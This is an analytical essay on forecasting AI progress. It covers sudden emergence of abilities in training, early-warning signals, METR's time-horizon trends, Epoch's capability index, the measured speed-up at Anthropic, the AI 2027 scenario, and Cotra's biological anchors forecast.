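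Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same kind of measure during training. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. In a typical run, the probability of the correct number stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, those copies are 1,000 steps apart. The jump came at a different time in each run, and in some small models it never came. It came earlier on average in larger models, and it occurred in all twenty runs of the two largest sizes.

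They also found that the model had mostly been missing certain attention patterns before the leap. When they imposed the patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved after the leap on the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence that something in the network changed, and it answers the scoring objection for these tasks. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and the main experiments tested only one prompt per task.

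An artificial task in the same study suggests why learning can be all or nothing. The network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits, out of 16 zeros and ones, was odd or even, without being told which three mattered. Knowing only two of the three gives no better accuracy than guessing. The researchers saw long plateaus followed by sudden improvements, each corresponding to the network finding the right digits for one part of the answer. When they built the right attention pattern into the network from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

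Random timing also makes charts of score against size harder to interpret. If three in ten small models and eight in ten larger ones learn a task, the average score rises smoothly from 30% to 80%, even though each model either learns it or doesn't. A company that trains only one very large model can't tell from the average whether that model will learn the task.

Two lines of work try to say where jumps will fall. One replaces model size with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which falls along a predictable curve as compute grows. Snell and colleagues draw on a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, among others, for the finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities whatever their size. They describe the score on a task as

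score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at B, the level of guessing, until the loss falls to E. As the loss falls further, the score rises linearly with slope A. The transition is continuous, like the one in the random network, because the slope changes abruptly at E but the score does not jump. A forecaster who knew E could estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it, but researchers normally learn E from models that have already passed it.

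The other approach derives the threshold from the structure of the training data. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) studies transformers learning an artificial language and compares their progress with percolation, the formation of a giant cluster in a network. If each sentence links one object to one property, a language with 1,000 objects and 1,000 properties has a million possible links. In a random network of this kind, a giant cluster appears once about 1,000 of those links are in place. With 4,000 properties it takes about 2,000 links, because the number needed grows with the square root of the number of properties. Once most objects and properties belong to one cluster, a transformer could in principle infer which unseen combinations make sense. The study uses a percolation model to predict how the point of emergence shifts when the structure of the language changes.

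The study also sets a stricter standard for emergence. Several tasks should improve suddenly and together, and the network should have learned some definite structure in the data at that point. Induction heads come closer to meeting this standard than GPT-3's arithmetic does. The researchers knew their artificial language completely because they had written it, but the standard is harder to apply to text from the internet, where nobody can count the objects, properties and links.

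### Attempts to forecast a jump

Snell and colleagues tried to predict E from models that still scored no better than chance. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models acquire the ability at a higher loss, so a weaker model is enough, and more examples raise this threshold further. The team measured the threshold for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

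They fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the later copies of the small model to find how early they could make a successful prediction. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability used 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced model available when a successful prediction became possible. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common sense. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadrupled every year, these factors would correspond to about six months to a year of warning.

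An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. The same team predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest one, and converted this into a rise from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. By that conversion, 0.1 nats would be a two- to threefold difference in size, about as large as the lead. Many of their predictions were off by much less than 0.1 nats, but the researchers knew in advance that the abilities would appear. They made the LLaMA 2 forecast, which had a range of 250 to 500 billion parameters, without that knowledge. They could not check it, and Meta trained its later, larger models on different data.

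Others have tried to predict when a jump will happen within a single training run. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) estimates the time left before grokking from a measure of how widely a network spreads its internal activity. The fitted formula explains 54% of the variation in that time. On average, the prediction first came within 20% of the true value about 12,000 steps before grokking, which is roughly half of the training budget. That overstates the useful warning time, since someone watching the run wouldn't know when the prediction had become accurate.

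Howe's 2026 study applies a stricter test, scoring each prediction on lead time and false alarms. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting values. He used the head that records the previous token, which is the first half of the induction mechanism, as a warning of the second half. The warning came a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run, before the models could continue repeated sequences. A prediction based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening. Howe then published his rule and tested it unchanged on new runs with a wider network and with a new artificial language. His 300-step prediction intervals contained the true time in 19 of 20 cases.

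These are good results for a narrow question. All 30 original runs acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing the middle of that range every time would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe also tried to break his rule. He made a language in which recording the previous token was useful for another reason, and blocked the networks from ever learning to continue repetitions. The warning gave a false alarm in all ten of these runs. A combined warning, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, gave none. When he halved the learning rate, the time between the warning and the ability's appearance more than doubled. The warning still came about 84% of the way to that point, so he replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, which passed a further test of five runs.

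Howe says he has not established that any of this works for frontier models. It requires knowing the forerunner of an ability, and nobody knows the forerunners of most worrying abilities. Counting false alarms also requires training runs in which the ability cannot appear, and companies don't train extra frontier models for that purpose. If it did work, a warning 84% of the way through three months of training would leave about two weeks of training.

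Researchers can also look for transitions without knowing the mechanism. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts a method from physics to find abrupt changes in what a model writes. The method can detect changes that nobody thought to test for, but it does not predict them.

### Warning signs from other sciences

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for general signs that a system is near a threshold, which they could use without knowing the system's mechanism. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a stable system takes longer to recover from disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of threshold. New random shocks then arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so measurements vary more and each one more closely resembles the one before.

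In the simplest model, a disturbance fades at a rate λ. The variance is proportional to 1/λ, and the correlation between measurements taken a time Δt apart is e^(−λΔt). If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation from one day to the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer could detect both changes without knowing how the system will behave past the threshold.

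The record outside AI is mixed. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing down in 88.2% of a group of students before they left their courses. The signal's value as an alarm also depends on how often it appears in students who stay. For example, if 5% of students left, and the signal appeared in 88% of them but also in 30% of the others, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. According to the study, a sudden event in a student's life can also cause a departure too quick for any signal.

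*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of bees, reached the opposite conclusion. It cites work on signals that falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice, and on the limited use of these methods with real data from lakes. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with many interacting parts, stable behaviour in some directions can hide growing variance in another. The absence of a signal is therefore poor evidence that a threshold is far away.

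Nobody seems to have shown that these general signals can predict capabilities in frontier AI. The grokking study uses critical slowing down to interpret its formula, but it measures entropy rather than how quickly a disturbed network recovers. Howe's warning comes from one known mechanism. He also tested a general measure of internal structure on grokking. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but new runs produced false alarms and showed that it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training. He makes a related criticism of a 2026 study by Hennick and Corlouer, which derives warning signs from the physics of phase transitions but does not report lead times or false-alarm rates.

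The standard theory also assumes that the control parameter changes slowly while someone takes many measurements. This is possible within a training run, where a company can save thousands of copies of a model. But compute may rise several-fold in a single step between generations of models, leaving no series of measurements that could show a rise in variance.

### From one skill to the whole world

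AI progress can be steady overall even if each skill appears suddenly. Suppose an AI has 1,000 skills to acquire, and the compute thresholds at which they appear are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a ten-thousandfold range. Each doubling of compute then adds about 75 skills. Training loss also improves smoothly while individual abilities jump. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others, that networks learn many separate pieces of skill and larger networks learn more of them.

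Overall progress would jump only if many thresholds lay close together or if one skill made many others possible. Learning from context is a skill of the second kind, since it lets a model attempt tasks its developers never trained it on. It emerges quickly, but it produces only a bump in the overall training curve, and small models have it too. This is some evidence against the idea that a key skill must transform everything at once, though Yudkowsky could reply that induction heads are one piece and the decisive piece is still missing. If that piece were the ability to do AI research unaided, its effect would depend on r, the returns to research effort, which experiments on grokking can't measure.

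A change of regime in society, such as Kelly's phase shift, would involve different quantities: how many people use AI systems, what firms allow the systems to do and how people respond to each other. It might not need any jump in capability. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (2022) simulates a population of humans and AI agents who influence one another's opinions. The control parameter is the share of AI agents, and past a certain share the prevailing opinion flips abruptly. That share is smaller when the humans influence each other less. The modellers chose the strengths of influence, so estimating the share at which real public opinion might flip would require measuring those strengths in a real population.

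## The measured speed-up in AI capability since 2024

A single skill can appear abruptly in a neural network while overall progress stays smooth, so forecasters prefer measures that combine many skills. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Both measures have risen faster since 2024. The speed-up is large enough to be evidence against a single steady exponential trend, but a one-time increase in the growth rate fits the data about as well as continuing acceleration does.

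### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI itself usually works several times faster. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of task length. In terms of odds, the curve is

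odds of success = (H/T)^b

where T is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In late 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons imply that b is about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would succeed on 90% of tasks that take about 7 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is far outside the data. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

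A model with a two-hour horizon solves about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knew the project would be quicker.

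### Three doubling times

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR saw no reason to fit a logistic curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The answer depends on which models one includes:

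| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours | August 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The last two columns extrapolate from Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is almost exactly five doublings from 320 minutes. Five doublings take less than 15 months at 89 days each and 32 months at 196 days each.

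The choice of starting year therefore moves the date by a year and a half. Uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon matters less. METR's 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which at the 89-day rate would put the month-long horizon between October 2026 and April 2027. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The middle row of the table is fairly consistent with this, since it reaches three months of work in about March 2028.

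Some of the apparent speed-up came from METR changing its tasks. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the estimates also sped up on the old tasks, doubling every 109 days since 2024 compared with every 196 days over the whole period.

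In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the starting point by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which delays the dates in the table by one to two months. The correction would also flatten the trend slightly if it lowered the values for recent models more than those for older ones.

### Epoch's index and the break in 2024

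No single benchmark covers the whole period, because early models score near zero on hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on easy tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to join many of them into one scale, now called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

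A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one with a capability ten points higher scores 73%, and one twenty points higher scores 88%.

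Each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A steady rise in the index therefore means exponential growth in those odds, as a steady rise in a chess rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The scale is set arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using a single scale is a simplification, chosen because nobody had tested more complicated ways of combining the benchmarks.

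According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which it describes as a 90% acceleration. It advises caution with scores from before 2023. Epoch AI also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, beginning in October 2024.

To date a break, one can fit a line that bends once and look for the bend that leaves the smallest errors. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so there has to be a penalty for the extra freedom. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better:

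BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A bend adds two parameters, its date and a second slope. With 30 models, the penalty for those two is 6.8, so the bend has to cut the sum of the squared errors by about a fifth to be worth including. A bend could also pass this test if the trend curves gently, because a bent line fits a curve better than a straight line does. So a bend is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weak evidence that anything happened on the date of the bend.

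Epoch's report also compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the AI models released up to some date, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated this. It did so for the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

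Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from fitting two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't identify the exact growth law.

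WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

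### Rival explanations for the break

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the cause of the speed-up. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, which matches the break in METR's horizon but is five months after the break in Epoch's index. Epoch points out that several things changed within a few months of each other. Companies let models use more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

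An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It attributes the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning and predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing power. If it started at 1% of the computing power for training and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would catch up with the total in about five years. If it grew thirtyfold a year, it would catch up in a little over two. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

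This is a good example of a speed-up that is bound to end but would look just like the start of an intelligence explosion while it lasted. The two explanations can be told apart only once reinforcement learning runs out of room to expand. If growth then slows, the break in the trend was probably a temporary boost, but if growth keeps accelerating, it would need another cause.

Recording the frontier as the best score from any company can also produce a bend in the trend. If one company improves by 8 points a year and a rival starts further behind but improves by 15, the best score starts rising faster when the rival takes the lead, though neither company has changed pace. Data from a single company avoid this problem.

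### Why the horizon has become hard to read

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three trends in the table above put the horizon past 16 hours by November 2026, so METR can't yet make the measurement that would distinguish between them.

The difficulty comes from a shortage of long tasks. The new set has 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, the point where its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the longest ones, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate of that point a lot. Even Opus 4.5's central estimate of five hours had an upper bound 2.3 times as high. For comparison, trends with doubling times of 89 and 131 days differ by a factor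 of about 2.5 after a year.

Longer tasks would help, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a problem that more tasks could not solve. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between an essential singularity and a coordinate singularity, which comes only from the choice of measurement. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole went to infinity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that different coordinates removed that infinity but not the one at the centre.

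Ord thinks an infinite time horizon would be a singularity of the removable kind. Suppose an AI makes ruinous mistakes at random, on average once every ten hours of human-equivalent work. Its 50% horizon is then 6.9 hours. If the mistake rate falls linearly to zero over two years, the horizon reaches 14 hours after one year, 69 hours with ten weeks to go, and infinity when the rate reaches zero. The horizon again follows a hyperbola, although the only change is a steady decline in mistakes.

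An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like METR's, however long. According to Ord, it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that an infinite horizon could contribute to an intelligence explosion, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works. Forecasters could learn something about reliability from a trend towards an infinite horizon in 2028, but little about when AI will match people in general.

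### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

METR avoided some of these limits by examining one company from the inside. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it access to internal data, staff interviews and the results of unreleased models. On 5 November, METR reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the overall pace was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

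METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but stressed how uncertain that share was, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times that pace without it. Staff still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

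This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop between AI and AI research has begun to affect the measured trend, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the cuts by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. METR noted that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast by comparison.

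The result depends heavily on unreleased models. An earlier figure from Anthropic, which excluded the newest of them, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. He may be right, but the public has to take the deciding data points on trust, and a one-time jump has very different implications for next year than a lasting acceleration.

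### The shrinking doublings of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and far surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon, with substantial weight on super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

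If the first doubling takes a time D, infinitely many doublings then fit into

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

This is the growth law with a growth exponent p of about 1.15, barely above the threshold for a blow-up. Starting again from Opus 4.5, it changes the earlier dates as follows:

| First doubling | 167 hours at a constant rate | 167 hours with shrinking doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
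| 196 days | August 2028 | February 2028 | April 2031 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | May 2027 | June 2029 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | November 2026 | April 2028 |

The authors argued that each doubling might need fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a two-month project can probably manage a four-month one, whereas moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require learning something new. They also reasoned that a system as capable as people could do tasks of any length, so the horizon has to reach infinity at some finite level of ability. This is a sensible argument about the horizon, and it makes Ord's point so important because a horizon that becomes infinite for this reason is no longer a useful measure.

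A physicist who blogs as titotal objected in June 2025 that the historical data gave little support to this curve, and that it made the forecast oddly insensitive to where AI stood at the time. The arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose the horizon in November 2025 had been 3.2 minutes instead of 320, with the same 131-day first doubling. At a constant rate, this hundredfold reduction would delay the month-long horizon by 29 months. With shrinking doublings, the delay is only 13 months, and the date of the infinite horizon doesn't change. The forecast then depends mostly on the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, which the forecasters chose by judgment.

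Early in 2026 the authors graded the scenario's first year and judged that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as they had described. Most of the predictions that were harder to quantify were on schedule. By then they had already moved their forecast for the full automation of coding several years later, based on a newer model (see the section on takeoff).

After METR's November report, Mowshowitz wrote that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. In that scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027. METR's figure of 1.9 is for total progress, which comes from both compute and algorithms. If half of the earlier progress came from algorithms, and compute still contributes at the same rate, algorithms must now be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before. Counting only the part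 that METR attributes to AI lowers this to about 2.4. Either figure in October 2026 would be close to the scenario's path or somewhat ahead of it, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for total progress implies a range of 1.6 to 5 for algorithms.

So the scenario looked too fast in early 2026 and perhaps too slow in November. These judgments are based on different quantities, since its authors graded the benchmark results and Mowshowitz compared the acceleration of research. METR found much more acceleration than many people had expected. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

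### A forecast that the peak came in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They modelled the history of AI as three S-curves added together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a height aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ when it rises fastest, and a width wᵢ. The fitted midpoints were 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. Jin and colleagues expect the present wave, based on deep learning, to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. They consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

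This has done badly as a forecast of capability. Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and at Anthropic the pace seems to have nearly doubled again since the supposed peak. But Jin and colleagues mainly used a running count of notable AI systems up to 2023, not a measure of capability, and checked the result against a count of research papers. A hundred minor systems would raise the count of systems far more than one model that outperforms them all.

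The forecast is still hard to judge on its own measure. A wide S-curve changes pace slowly near its midpoint, and by November 2026 the forecast curve implies only about 7% fewer new systems a year than at the peak. The data also ended before the midpoint, so the estimated peak depends on a slowdown that had barely begun. A separate fit for papers on language put the fastest growth in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which makes the method look unreliable for dating peaks.

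An exponential fitted the count of systems much worse than the three S-curves did, which Jin and colleagues take as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But they also tried a log-periodic power law, an oscillating curve with a finite critical date that Johansen and Sornette used for population. It explained 99.95% of the variation, against 99.96% for the S-curves. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the results were 168.9 and 168.6. A model that levels off and a model with a singularity therefore fit the same data about equally well.

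The forecast is also hard to disprove. Jin and colleagues allow for a fourth wave and say that new waves begin before old ones end, so if progress continues into the 2040s, someone could defend the forecast by saying that reasoning models started that wave. To make the prediction testable, Jin and colleagues would have to state in advance what counts as a fundamental innovation.

### Curves that the data can separate

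A single straight line fitted to Epoch's index since 2023, or to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, now forecasts later models worse than several alternatives do. This is reasonable evidence against exponential growth at a constant rate, at least for programming and mathematics. Logistic curves that would already have slowed noticeably also fit these measures poorly, but a logistic curve with a distant ceiling remains possible.

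The data can't yet show whether progress has followed two exponentials joined by a break or a curve that keeps bending upwards. Suppose the index rises by a steady 15 points a year on one path, while on another the pace starts at 15 points a year and grows by 40% a year. After one year the paths are less than 3 points apart, and Epoch's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, was almost 7 points wide. After two years the gap is about 13 points, which is clearly visible if the scale stays comparable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change of statistical method on 4 November 2026. A forecaster would need to recalculate the old scores with the new method before looking for another bend.

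The combined revenue of several companies can appear to accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic started with 10% of the two companies' total revenue, and OpenAI grew 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold every year, the total would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Growth in the total would look super-exponential until Anthropic made up most of it, and would then level off at tenfold a year.

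The two accelerations in capability, in 2024 and from late 2025, could similarly have had separate causes, one after the other. If the slope on a logarithmic scale kept doubling every eighteen months or so, capability would follow a double exponential, the curve Kurzweil preferred, but two doublings with different suspected causes are weak evidence for a law. The accelerations also do not amount to a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Epoch's division into reasoning and other models describes a change of regime, with a jump and a new slope, but companies caused that change by training their models differently, and no one has identified a quantity that crossed a critical value in 2024.

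## The biological anchors forecast and the charge that future methods will differ

METR and Epoch AI measure how fast AI is improving, but not how far it still has to go. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that distance by asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) and when someone would be able to afford it. Such a system might, for example, raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. Her report is the most detailed attempt to predict when TAI will arrive from the AI methods of its day, and its critics object that the decisive method may not exist yet.

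### Six guesses at the training compute

Cotra measured training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. She started from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then supposed that a transformative model would need ten times that rate because engineers' designs were cruder than evolution's.

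Three of her six anchors assume an ordinary neural network of that size. The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the FLOP used per second of the model's experience, and H, the effective horizon, is how much experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. N is the number of such pieces, which rises with the number of parameters. With F at 10¹⁶, a horizon of 32 seconds and N at about 3 × 10¹³, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns from the results of year-long projects must run for a simulated year to get each piece of feedback.

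| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁷ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ |
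| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

A brain running for 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because neural networks learn slowly. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm performing 10⁴ FLOP a second.

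She doubted the lifetime anchor because companies could already afford training runs nearly that large, and she thought one of them would have built a transformative model if it were so cheap. She therefore lowered the probability of amounts below 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised this anchor's median to 10²⁸. Her argument looks weaker now because within a few years companies were paying for far larger runs and earning billions from the results, which few investors had expected in 2020. However, none of those systems is transformative in her sense.

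Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the six anchors and left 10% for the chance that all of them are much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. David Roodman objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach in a review quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Averaging does hide a large disagreement, since the long- and short-horizon anchors differ ten-million-fold and cannot both be right. But Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast date.

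### From compute to a date

Cotra then projected how much compute a dollar would buy, how much developers would spend on one training run, and how much their algorithms would improve. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable once the compute developers can buy, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, exceeds the amount that training it would have required with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the oldest one had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, because she reasoned that researchers can't aim directly at a transformative model nobody has built, as they can at a fixed test. She also wrote that she had spent less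 time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecasting model.

Alexander's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In her 2022 *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gives her 2020 conclusions as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and moves the median to 2040.

### Moravec's date and Yudkowsky's objection

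Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as a series of imagined arguments with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec studied the retina and estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He worked out when supercomputers would be that fast and predicted strong AI for around 2010. His hardware forecast was good, and even cautious, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky dates a computer of the required speed to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already more than three times as fast in 2002.

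Yudkowsky mentions two more forecasts of this kind, Kurzweil's and one from around 2006 that put the computation done by evolution at about 10⁴³ operations. He thinks Cotra repeated their mistake. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on the available hardware, what people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the hardware but have almost no idea how to plot the other two.

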